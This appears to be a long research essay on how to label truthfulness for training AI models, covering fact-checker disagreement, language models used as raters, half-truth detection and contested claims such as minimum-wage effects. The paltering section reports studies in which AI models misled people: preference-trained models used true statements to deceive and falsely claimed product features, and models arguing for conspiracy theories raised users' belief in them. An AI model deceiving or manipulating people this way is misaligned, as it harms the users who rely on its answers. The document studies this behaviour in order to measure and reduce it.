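In the journal *Critical Review*, Uscinski and Butler's *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions about events that have not happened yet. They thought both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate about them. Amazeen replied in the same journal, in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), that Uscinski and Butler had repeated the selection problem they were criticising, because their sample included outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. In earlier work on television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, Amazeen had found fact-checkers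 highly consistent. But she had counted all degrees of inaccuracy as the same because, she told Poynter, Pinocchios and Truth-O-Meter levels did not line up.

Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that claims about the causes of political, social and economic events are contestable in a way that plain facts are not. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser that gives this last point some support. In that study, three fact-checkers agreed on whether climate change exists but not on the consequences of the national debt.

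Uscinski is right that agreement cannot rule out a shared bias. One remedy is to check verdicts against the original evidence. Markowitz and three colleagues did this for ten statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had checked, without using any published fact-checks. They agreed unanimously on eight and by three to one on the other two, and their verdicts supported the published ones. Ten statements are too few to be conclusive, but a labeling team could do the same with several hundred and choose checkers with different politics. According to The Washington Stand, Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced groups of laypeople could match professional fact-checkers.

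Critics also object to how fact-checkers choose claims. An archive can be lopsided even if every verdict in it is correct. Lee and colleagues found that 29% of Snopes's articles rated a claim True or Mostly True, compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. A model trained on PolitiFact's archive could do quite well by predicting that every claim is false. If the editors also scrutinize one party's doubtful statements more closely, a model that sees the speaker's name will learn to rate that party's claims as less likely to be true. Markowitz and colleagues tried to test for a partisan difference using President Biden's first 100 days, but had only 11 suitable PolitiFact checks.

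Clearer rules for choosing claims would help answer the charge. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) describes a way to choose them by the harm they might do, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. This makes sense for a newsroom, but harmful rumours are a poor sample of what people ask a chatbot, so a developer using them for training would need to add plenty of ordinary true statements.

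### Language models as raters

Human fact-checkers are slow, so developers would like language models to do the rating. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tested how the number of rating levels affects a model's accuracy. They gave Meta's Llama 3 models 17,856 PolitiFact claims and web search results that excluded fact-checking sites. They merged Pants on Fire with False, and counted Half True as true in the two-level version. The table shows the best model's accuracy, with the last column corrected for guessing using the formula for kappa.

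| Levels | Guessing | Best model | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.1% | 73.4% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 37.1% | 58.9% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 21.3% | 40.5% | 0.24 |

Accuracy falls as levels are added, only partly because guessing correctly gets harder. As with Ana and Ben, the two-level score is higher partly because it hides confusion between neighbouring levels. Sahitaj and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the ratings, and its accuracy with five levels was about the same, at 39%.

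DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on all six levels of PolitiFact's scale. They measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each level equal weight, however rare it is. Ordinary models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 without outside sources. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. GPT-4o got the best score, 0.90, when it was given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which included the verdict. These high scores mostly show that a model can find and copy a rating, which doesn't help with claims nobody has checked.

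Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, measured how much such hints matter. Their annotators removed sentences that gave away the verdict, such as "but this photo doesn't show it", from nearly 3,000 PolitiFact articles. Three small models had macro F1 scores between 0.37 and 0.59 with the hints, and between 0.20 and 0.26 without them. Slightly rewording the instructions also changed some scores by up to 10 points, so a developer should keep the wording constant when comparing models or scales.

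Models that may decline to answer are hard to compare by accuracy alone. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73% on the claims it classified, but it declined to classify 43%, so it gave a correct verdict on only about 42% of all claims. The smallest Llama model was less accurate, at 63%, but declined only 10%, so it gave a correct verdict on about 56% of all claims. Which model is the better rater depends on what happens to the claims it skips.

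These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of social media corrections, reports results for the more recent GPT-5.4. The model correctly classified 91% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated False or Mostly False, but only 66% of those rated True or Mostly True. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 92% and 52%. The data contained no Half True claims, which should have made the task easier. The models were judging how misleading each claim was, though, and an accurate claim can mislead. Still, a developer who used such scores to reward truthfulness would penalise many accurate answers.

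DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 also struggled at the true end of the scale, correctly rating 47% of Mostly True claims but only 10% of True ones. Anyone who uses a model as a rater should therefore check its accuracy at each level, because the overall figure for an archive full of false claims will hide this weakness.

### The limit that disagreement sets

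Disagreement among raters also limits how well any model can score against their labels. Suppose 80% of qualified raters would call a claim Half True and 20% would call it Mostly False. Two raters picked at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A model does best by always answering "Half True", which matches a random rater 80% of the time.

More generally, if two raters agree on a share *A* of claims, the best possible model will match one rater on a share between *A* and the square root of *A*. For Ana and Ben, that range is 56% to 75% with five levels and 86% to 93% with two. For the 49 matches in Lim's 77 claims, it is 64% to 80%.

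The upper limit assumes that the raters are interchangeable and judge independently, which is not quite true of two organisations with their own rules. A model trained and tested only on PolitiFact's ratings could exceed the limit by learning PolitiFact's habits, such as placing the burden of proof on the speaker. This would raise its score without improving its factual knowledge.

The 40.5% that Sahitaj and colleagues report for five levels is well below these limits, so noisy labels were probably not the main obstacle for that model. On 200 claims, Shukla and colleagues' three annotators and PolitiFact's published ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which corresponds to about 77% agreement on their five equally common levels. This agreement may be inflated, because the same annotators had removed the verdicts from the articles and might have remembered some of them. Still, a rater with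 good evidence can apparently do much better than 40%. As models improve and their scores approach the limit, differences between those scores will be weaker evidence of which model is more truthful.

The limit applies to a model's measured score, not necessarily to its knowledge. Random mistakes in training labels tend to cancel out over many examples, so a model can become more accurate than the people who labeled its data. Some of its correct answers will then count as wrong because the test labels are mistaken. If Ana and Ben make independent mistakes at the same rate, their 86% agreement on two levels implies that each is wrong on about 7.6% of claims, and a perfect model would score only about 92% against either one's labels. Taking the majority verdict of three such raters would cut the error rate to 1.6%, so extra raters are especially valuable for the test set. They help less with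 contested claims, where the split may reflect real disagreement. Some training methods use the full distribution of verdicts instead of the majority.

Mistakes that raters share do not cancel out, so the model learns them. They also leave kappa high, so a developer can find them only by checking a sample of the labels against the original evidence, including labels on which every rater agreed.

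## Labelling half-truths and misleading framing

Checking labels against the original evidence finds claims with the wrong verdict, but it misses answers that leave the reader believing something false even though every claim is labelled correctly. PolitiFact's "Half True" rating does not single out these answers either, because it also covers partly inaccurate statements.

### Checking a text claim by claim

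Long answers are hard to rate as a whole, so developers often split them into short claims, check each one separately, and use the share that are correct as a score or reward. FActScore, a method from 2023, works this way.

Such a score doesn't account for how the claims fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, an algorithm shuffled them, and the model wrote them up in the new order as a smooth story. In one example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The rearranged version contains the same events, but the outing with John comes first and seems to provoke the violence, so Amy appears to be to blame.

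A good checker should score a faithful summary higher than a rearranged one. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same model did so 64% of the time when it read the whole text. Newer models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but they could not improve FActScore much, because it splits the text before checking it and so loses the order of events.

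The rearranged stories arguably contain false claims, since a story that puts the outing first implies that it happened first. Zheng and colleagues built a checker, DoveScore, that compares both events and their order, and it did over 8% better than the other claim-by-claim methods. Extracting more kinds of claim therefore helps with some misleading texts, but it helps less when the reader has to supply the false conclusion.

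Most tests of factual accuracy share this weakness. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the kind of deception they measure. It puts all eleven of its factual-accuracy benchmarks, including FActScore and TruthfulQA, in the same category, apparently fabrication, and lists none of them under omission.

### Splitting claims and restoring context

Claimify, the tool described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), uses a language model to split an answer into short claims, and half-truths can go undetected at each step. The model works sentence by sentence. It first removes anything that can't be verified, then settles ambiguous wording if the context allows, and finally writes out claims that make sense on their own.

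Jim Justice's post about credit card debt shows the problem with the first step. Besides the $1 trillion figure, the post said that "Bidenomics" was hammering Americans and that Biden's policies had hurt the economy, "requiring families to rely on credit cards to make ends meet". A tool that keeps only verifiable content would probably drop the claim about hammering and might drop the one about Biden's policies. PolitiFact also rated only the debt figure. But most of the post's message is in the sentences around the figure, so a rater should at least label the one about Biden's policies as a separate claim. That claim is much harder to rate, because "hurt our economy" is vague and the economists PolitiFact quoted did not agree on how responsible Biden was.

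At the second step, Claimify sets a sentence aside if a group of readers would probably not agree on what it means. It might well set aside Ben Carson's sentence, in which the word "anyone" led Snopes and PolitiFact to nearly opposite ratings. This keeps doubtful verdicts out of the labels. In training, however, it would encourage ambiguity in a model's output, because nobody would mark an ambiguous sentence wrong.

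The third step has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, one for each state. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Extracting trivial truths would raise an answer's score without making the answer more accurate.

Short claims can also lose the context that made them true. Suppose John Smith defends government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. A tool might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations", and a fact-checker might then find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and call the claim false. Tools therefore restore some context, a step researchers call decontextualisation. To decide how much context a claim needs, Metropolitansky and Larson write the fullest possible version of it, look up evidence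 for the short and full versions separately, and compare the verdicts. They count missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict.

That rule is sensible for checking claims, but half-truths pass it. The fullest version of Justice's claim would say that American credit card balances, in dollars, exceeded $1 trillion for the first time in the second quarter of 2023. Both that version and the short one are true, so by this rule nothing is missing.

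In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) survey 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and find none with a formal standard for writing out a claim correctly. They note that decontextualisation works out what words like "they" refer to, but does not settle which measure, period or population a claim is about. The measure matters for Justice's claim because credit card debt was at a record in dollars while household debt as a whole was shrinking relative to the economy.

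### Looking for what a claim leaves out

A rater can also start from the conclusion a claim suggests and look for omitted facts that would undermine it. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits "critical hidden evidence", information that would make its implied message significantly more or less plausible. Their system, TRACER, separates the evidence a claim presents from the evidence it leaves out, then infers the implied message and lists the assumptions behind it. It uses a language model to judge whether the message would still hold if each assumption were false, and looks for omitted evidence that bears on the assumptions the message depends on.

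One example is the claim that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". Bills had risen, and a claim-by-claim checker rated it true. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found that electricity rates had risen faster under President Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 political claims, 406 of which counted as half-true. HiSS, a checker that splits claims into parts, found 38% of the half-truths (about 154) on its own and 67% (about 271) with TRACER added. Adding TRACER also increased the number of other claims wrongly called half-true, from about 133 to 219. Without the final check on assumptions, the combined system identified half-truths slightly better but made more mistakes on the other claims.

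These results probably overstate how well TRACER would do on a new claim. Its evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, so a reporter had already found the missing context. Tang and colleagues removed the section of each article that explains the rating, but the rest can still contain hints like those Shukla and colleagues had to remove.

Tang and colleagues treat every Mostly True or Half True rating as a sign of an accurate claim with missing context. That does not fit a Half True statement included in *Beware of deception* (2023), an earlier project on detecting half-truths. A Florida Democratic Party advertisement said that Rick Scott cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. The fact-checker questioned whether the two cuts were connected, a connection the advertisement stated openly.

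*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system that looks for omissions by comparing a news story with similar stories from the preceding days, so it doesn't need a fact-checker's article. A language model then suggests why the story left something out, such as to summarise or to play down a political motive. OmiGraph improved existing misinformation detectors by an average of 5.4% on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a system finds with how often its detections are right. The method seems useful for answers about current events, although it can't find a fact that every outlet left out. Its guesses about motive are a weaker basis for labels, because an innocent omission can mislead a reader as much as a deliberate one.

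### Labeling the belief that a message produces

In Yi's Reader-Centric Misleadingness Understanding (RCMN) scheme, annotators write down two interpretations of each message. The *likely reader interpretation* is what the message encourages people to conclude, and the *evidence-warranted interpretation* is what the evidence supports. If the two differ, the annotators choose the main mechanism that produced the gap. They also label how emotional the message is and whether it seems intended to inform, persuade or distort.

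The dataset contains 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025, mostly by politicians and social media users. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the evidence from fact-checking articles, a model proposed the first labels, and people checked and corrected them. The table shows how often each mechanism occurred among the 2,052 messages labelled with one. The last column gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) of Claude Fable 5, the best of five models at identifying the mechanism.

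| Mechanism | What the message does | Share | Claude Fable 5's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | Encourages a conclusion that the evidence does not support | 24.8% | 0.58 |
| Exaggeration | Overstates a number, a risk or how certain something is | 22.8% | 0.65 |
| Omission | Leaves out context or picks evidence selectively | 17.6% | 0.46 |
| Fabrication | Invents or alters content | 16.1% | 0.63 |
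| Miscontextualisation | Places real content in the wrong time, place or setting | 11.2% | 0.51 |
| Misattribution | Credits words or actions to the wrong source | 7.5% | 0.41 |

Unsupported inference, omission and miscontextualisation make up 54% of these cases. These mechanisms are the most likely to get past a claim-by-claim check because they can mislead through accurate statements. Some of these messages presumably contain false claims too. The sample comes from fact-checkers, so the shares may be quite different for chatbot answers.

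Yi then tested whether models could reproduce the labels from the message and a short description of its context, without the fact-checking evidence. The models did well on the likely reader interpretation, with 84% to 97% of their versions fully matching the reference in meaning. They did much worse on the mechanism, where the best macro-F1 across the six mechanisms and "not misleading" was 0.52. This makes sense, because a model can often infer what a message implies without being able to identify the facts it leaves out.

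The high figures for reader interpretations need some caution, though, because annotators inferred what readers would conclude and the study did not ask a sample of readers. The description of the context can also reveal the answer. For the credit card claim, the models received a description saying that Justice had posted the figure while criticising Biden's economic policies and had connected it to families relying on credit cards. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models tested, also helped to prepare the data, which may partly explain why it scored about 0.96 on recognising persuasive and distortive intent, well above the other four.

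A more serious gap is that only 63 of the 2,216 messages were not misleading, so a program that labelled every message misleading would be right about 97% of the time on the messages with a clear label. Claude Fable 5 had an F1 of only 0.39 on the "not misleading" group, and the other four models scored below 0.19.

False alarms matter much more for a chatbot, because most of its answers are presumably not misleading. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers mislead, and a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the fair answers. It will flag 45 misleading answers and 190 fair ones, so about four out of five penalties will be mistakes. The 63 fair messages in RCMN are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. If a checker wrongly flagged 13 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 32%. A developer who wants to use this scheme for training should first add several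 hundred fair answers, including some that are one-sided in tone but accurate in what they suggest.

### The credit card claim

Yi's paper shows the credit card claim as a sample input but not its reference labels. On the facts in Moseberry's article, a rater could label it like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict on the claim | True |
| Likely reader interpretation | Biden's policies have pushed American families into record debt |
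| Evidence-warranted interpretation | Card debt is at a record in dollars, but household debt has fallen relative to the economy. Inflation with several causes appears to have driven the rise in card debt |
| Mechanism | Unsupported inference |
| Emotional arousal | High |
| Intent | Persuasive or distortive |

Unlike "Mostly True", these labels separate the accurate figure from the doubtful conclusion. A developer could reward a model for getting the figure right and still penalize it for giving a misleading overall impression. The second interpretation could also be used as an example answer for training by imitation.

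The mechanism is less clear. "Omission" would also be reasonable, because the post encourages its conclusion partly by leaving out the other debt figures. RCMN requires one main mechanism, so two careful raters could give different labels while agreeing on everything important. This may partly explain why models score poorly on mechanisms. The disagreement matters fairly little for a reward, which depends on whether the reader's conclusion is warranted. The mechanism is more useful for finding out what a model tends to do wrong.

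The last two fields, emotional arousal and intent, seem the least useful for training a chatbot. Nearly 14% of the misleading messages in RCMN had low emotional arousal, so a calm tone doesn't guarantee that an answer is fair. Raters can't observe intent, and an answer can mislead readers even if nobody meant it to.

Misleading framing is easier to label in chatbot answers than in social media posts because the user's question helps show what the user will conclude. If someone asks whether credit card debt has ever been higher, "It is above $1 trillion for the first time" is a good answer. If someone asks whether Biden's policies are driving families into debt, the same sentence suggests a "yes" that the evidence does not support. Raters should therefore always see the question and label the answer as a reply to it.

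### Models that mislead with true statements

Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead *paltering*. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. The paper examines how training a model on people's preferences affects this behaviour.

Liang and colleagues' main experiment used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which the assistant had information about the features of three products, while the customer could see only the prices. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Satisfaction rose, but paltering increased by 57.8%. (They do not specify whether this means percentage points.) In a sales setting, pleasing customers can easily conflict with informing them, and the increase was much smaller on two other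 sets of questions, at 7.9% for a range of advice tasks and about 4% for political topics.

The training also made outright falsehoods more common. When the assistant had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 12% of cases before training and 68% afterwards. A claim-by-claim check would catch these answers, but paltering became the more harmful problem. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value that customers got from their decisions. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at just over 0.5. Developers who penalized only false and unsupported claims would miss the tactic that harmed customers most.

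Paltering is hard to label directly. Liang and colleagues had people rate answers for it and for three other kinds of misleading language, and the raters' agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a measure similar to kappa. The AI judge used in the experiments matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but a majority means little when individual raters barely agree. Asking what a customer would believe about the product might work better than asking whether the assistant was paltering. In a shopping test, developers can also check whether the customer chose a suitable product.

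Those models were small and are now old. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false.

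In one experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories and raised participants' belief in them by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the next experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell to 4.55 points. The same instruction did not significantly weaken the model's arguments against conspiracy theories.

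This is a large improvement for one added instruction, but the average combines two different results. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because it changed its position while presenting accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, and belief rose by roughly 7.6 points. That is 64% of the earlier effect, even though the instruction had removed most of the false claims.

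The remaining false claims might explain some of the remaining rise in belief. Costello and colleagues examined this by looking at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where belief still rose by 5.1 points. They conclude that the model was paltering, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. Another AI system rated the claims' accuracy, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

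Their last experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 points, and 89% of its claims for them were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, although only 41% of its claims were false. For these two models, the share of false claims was a poor guide to how much they misled people. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points in the group assigned to it. A model can therefore learn to behave as if it matters where an argument leads, as well as whether each step is accurate.

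### Which omissions matter

Every answer leaves out some context. If raters penalized every omission, training would reward long answers full of caveats. Raters therefore need a materiality test, which is a rule for deciding which omissions count.

Metropolitansky and Larson's rule is too narrow for this purpose because it depends only on whether the added context would change the verdict on the claim. Tang and colleagues' definition is closer, since it concerns the implied message, but raters must largely decide for themselves what "significantly" means. For chatbot answers, one could call an omission material if adding a single sentence, stating a well-supported fact, would lead a typical person asking that question to a substantially different conclusion or decision. Developers can test this by showing some people the answer and others the answer with the extra sentence, then asking both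 groups the same question about what they concluded. This would be too expensive for every label, but a few hundred cases would show whether raters predict the result well.

Some omissions are easy to judge. A buyer who hears that a car has never failed an inspection would reconsider on learning that it has never been inspected. In a political example from Tang and colleagues, a politician says that the lowest unemployment in 50 years shows that the government's policies are working. They consider the fact that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work material, but not the fact that hiring was especially strong in hospitality and retail.

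The credit card claim is much harder. Many readers would worry less if they knew household debt had fallen relative to the economy, so that omission looks material. But Moseberry's article also quotes a data analyst who said more people were falling behind on card payments, which would make readers worry more. Credit cards also account for only 6% of household debt, so the overall ratio is weak evidence of whether families depend on them. If raters consider one fact at a time, they may mark several omissions as material even though a reader who knew all the facts would be about as worried as before. It is better to compare the answer with a version that includes all the main facts.

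The choice of those facts can mislead too. Wisconsin Watch (2024) confirmed a later Republican claim about credit card debt, which had risen 43% between Biden's inauguration and August 2024. For comparison, it added that the debt had risen 17% between early 2017 and early 2020, a shorter period that ends just before the pandemic. Another writer could choose different dates, or adjust for inflation, and leave readers with a different impression.

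Experts may disagree about what the evidence warrants even when they have all the facts. In Moseberry's article, economist John Deskins said that the causes of inflation were much larger than any particular Biden policy, while economist Gary Burtless thought that Biden should "assume some responsibility", as should members of Congress who voted for pandemic spending. If raters are similarly divided over whether an omission is material, the developer should record the split and not apply a penalty. In Liang and colleagues' study, the AI judge always agreed with the human majority when at least 80% of the raters gave the same verdict. Penalising an answer only when a similar share of raters agree that an omission is material would let some half-truths through, but it would also protect many short, fair answers.

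## Labelling claims on which informed people disagree

People call a claim "contested" in three situations, which need different labels. In the first, specialists disagree. Economists who have read the same studies for years still disagree about how the minimum wage affects jobs, and better instructions for raters would not change that. In the second, specialists agree but much of the public doesn't. In the third, everyone accepts the facts and the dispute is about values.

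### Three kinds of dispute

A developer can usually classify a disputed claim by asking two questions. The first is whether people who agreed on every fact would still disagree about the claim. If they would, the dispute is about values. If not, the second question is whether specialists who know the evidence disagree. If they do, the evidence is divided. If they don't, the claim is settled, even if many other people dispute it.

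| Dispute | Example | What the label records | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided evidence | Raising the minimum wage noticeably reduces low-skilled employment | How qualified judges split, with the exact wording and the date | Reports the split and explains what it turns on |
| Settled evidence, public dispute | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism | False, with the public dispute in a separate field | Says the claim is false and explains the evidence |
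| Values | The government should raise the minimum wage | No truth verdict, only whether the answer describes the main positions fairly | Sets out the positions and gets the facts behind them right |

Under the rule for divided evidence, raters would mark down an answer that says minimum wages reduce employment, and also one that says research has disproved this. They should probably mark down "nobody knows" as well, because many economists expect small increases in the minimum wage to have small effects on employment.

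The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism shows why public opinion should not affect the verdict. Large studies have found no link. If a label averaged the views of specialists and the public, it would fall above "false", and a model trained on it could tell a worried parent that the question is still open. Saying that the vaccine's safety "remains controversial" accurately describes the public debate, but it misleads a parent asking about the medical evidence.

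The rule for values works well for "the government should raise the minimum wage" but badly for "slavery was wrong". People could agree on all the facts about slavery and still disagree about whether it was wrong, yet hardly anyone would want a neutral answer. Developers therefore need exceptions, and choosing them is a value judgment.

Some claims need to be split before they can be labelled. "Raising the minimum wage hurts the poor" combines a factual question about jobs and pay with a judgment about how to weigh one worker's lost job against another's higher wage. There is also no natural point at which evidence becomes settled. If 85% of specialists reject a claim, one developer might call it false and another contested. Storing the percentage lets developers postpone that choice until they set the reward.

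### A poll of economists as a label

The Kent A. Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls prominent economists on policy claims. In 2013 it asked its American panel whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour "would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment". Of the 38 panelists, 13 (34%) agreed, 12 (32%) disagreed and 9 (24%) were uncertain. One had no opinion, three did not answer, and nobody agreed or disagreed strongly. When the center weighted the answers by the economists' confidence, 40% agreed, 38% disagreed and 22% were uncertain.

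A developer could use these numbers as the label. Keeping all three counts is better than averaging them, because an average near 0.5 would hide the split, and some training methods can use the counts directly.

The economists' comments suggest that they split partly over wording. Michael Greenstone and Joseph Altonji disagreed about the evidence. Greenstone thought it "pretty decisively" showed no effect on employment, while Altonji thought it showed a small negative one. But David Cutler expected finding work to become "a bit harder" and was unsure whether this counted as "noticeably", and Richard Schmalensee thought there would surely be some effect but that "noticeably" was a reach. Asking each economist for an estimated percentage would separate disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about what "noticeably" means.

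The center has since asked about a $15 minimum wage, with different wording each time.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment (2013) | 34% | 24% | 32% |
| $15 by 2020 would make the employment rate for low-wage workers substantially lower (2015) | 26% | Nearly 40% | 24% |
| $15 would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states (2021) | Large share | Large share | Few |

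The 2015 percentages come from the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* and from Chicago Booth, which added that only 5% of the panel felt strongly. In 2021, about 40 responses were mostly divided between "agree" and "uncertain" (econlife, 2021). Disagreement had apparently shrunk, probably in part because the wording had changed. Judith Chevalier noted in her Clark Center response that the new statement said "lower" rather than "substantially lower", and that no study could rule out some effect. Abhijit Banerjee asked whether a doubling of wages with a 1% fall in employment would count as a yes or a no. The pandemic had also made several panelists more nervous about a large increase, so the wording can't explain the whole change.

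Since September 2022, the Clark Center's polls have used only two words to describe the size of an effect, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour being studied, and "measurable" refers to whether the direction of the effect is clear. A labelling team could adopt this rule with almost no effort.

A user who asks about a $15 minimum wage should not get the result of the 2013 poll about $9, which is weak evidence even about a $9 wage today, because prices and other wages have risen. The general claim, with no amount or date, doesn't exactly match any of the polls. A good answer to it could say that economists are divided, that many expect little job loss from modest increases, and that they are less sure about large ones.

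The 2013 poll also shows that economists' views on a policy's effects can differ from their views on whether it is desirable. The panel's second question was whether the costs of the $9 wage were small enough, compared with the benefits to low-skilled workers who could find jobs, to make it a desirable policy. Although the panel was almost evenly split on employment, 47% called the policy desirable and only 11% disagreed. Austan Goolsbee commented that the answer depended on one's "social welfare function", or how one weighs gains and losses to different people. A developer who used the 47% as evidence that minimum wages don't reduce employment would confuse the two questions.

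### Should there be a "contested" label?

The main argument for a contested label is that a binary one would be arbitrary. If a developer labelled the claim by picking at random one of the 25 economists who agreed or disagreed, it would have a 52% chance of being labelled "true" and a 48% chance of being labelled "false". A contested label also lets the developer handle such claims differently, for instance by rewarding an accurate description of the disagreement.

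One objection is that the label invites false balance, presenting two sides as equally well supported when they aren't. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, even though they had seen the full count. This is a concern for chatbots because they can easily write "some experts say X, while others say Y."

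Recording the proportions helps distinguish a 97-to-3 split from a 13-to-12 split. Koehler's result suggests that this isn't enough if the answer gives both sides equal space. Raters should therefore check both whether the answer states the numbers correctly and how much space it gives each side.

Contested labels may also encourage companies and political groups to pay for dissent, if enough of it can change a label from "false" to "contested". Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and a 1969 industry memo called doubt "our product". Developers can make such campaigns harder by counting only people with relevant expertise, checking who pays them, and asking dissenters to name the evidence behind their view. A well-funded campaign can still hire people with real credentials, so developers should examine the studies as well as count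 the experts on each side.

Models will also learn to call settled claims contested if training never penalizes that answer. The training data should therefore include many claims that the public disputes but specialists don't, with "experts disagree" marked as wrong.

The hardest objection is that whoever chooses the experts and the question can influence the verdict. Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* reports a survey of more than 160 American economists by the Employment Policies Institute, a think tank that has long opposed minimum-wage increases. Nearly three-quarters of them opposed a $15 minimum wage, and 96% opposed one over $20. Economists appear largely agreed in this survey and divided in the Clark Center's, but the two surveys asked different questions. The institute asked whether economists opposed a policy, which depends partly on values,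 while the Clark Center asked about employment. The two groups also chose their economists differently.

Publishing the selection rule and the full question would let outsiders spot such differences. Developers could also compare several panels. The Clark Center also put its later $15 question to a European panel, where Franklin Allen of Imperial College London commented that the international evidence seemed mixed. Whoever chooses the panel and the question would still have power over the label. Binary labels give someone the same power but make it harder to see, because a dataset that marks the minimum-wage claim "true" doesn't show that another rater would have marked it "false". A contested label seems worth having if it comes with the numbers and applies only to divided evidence.

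### Recording who asserts what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to store contested claims. The goal is to train a model to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without learning to imitate the people who wrote them. The method would rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what. "Minimum wages destroy jobs" would become "agent A asserted that minimum wages destroy jobs", with the source and date. Only direct measurements, proofs and computed results would enter the data as plain facts.

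Philosophers dispute whether some contested claims, such as moral ones, have a truth value at all. Bengio and colleagues argue that "agent A asserts x" is true or false whatever the status of x. For example, one can check whether somebody said "torture is wrong" without settling any question in moral philosophy. The same is true of "Red is the best color", which looks like a factual claim but expresses a preference.

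This has a clear advantage for training data, because raters who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree that Greenstone saw decisive evidence of no effect and that 13 of 38 panelists agreed with the center's statement.

However, a user who asks whether minimum wages reduce employment wants to know about employment. Answering only with accurate attributions could also mislead, for example by quoting Greenstone and leaving out Altonji. The design addresses the gap between assertion and fact with a hidden variable. Whenever someone asserts x, the model must assign a probability to "x is true" as one possible explanation of why they said it. The truth of x may be the simplest explanation if many independent sources assert it, but if they all work for a company that profits from x, that interest could also explain their claims.

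The result depends heavily on whether the sources are independent. Suppose an economist is twice as likely to agree with the $9 statement if it is true as if it is false, and twice as likely to disagree if it is false. If each economist were a separate piece of evidence, 13 agreements and 12 disagreements would move even odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. But they have read many of the same papers, so the real shift should be smaller. Ten further economists repeating one lobby group's report would multiply the odds by 1,024 if the model wrongly treated them as independent. Recognising copied opinions would be a good defence against manufactured disagreement, which would easily fool a model without this ability.

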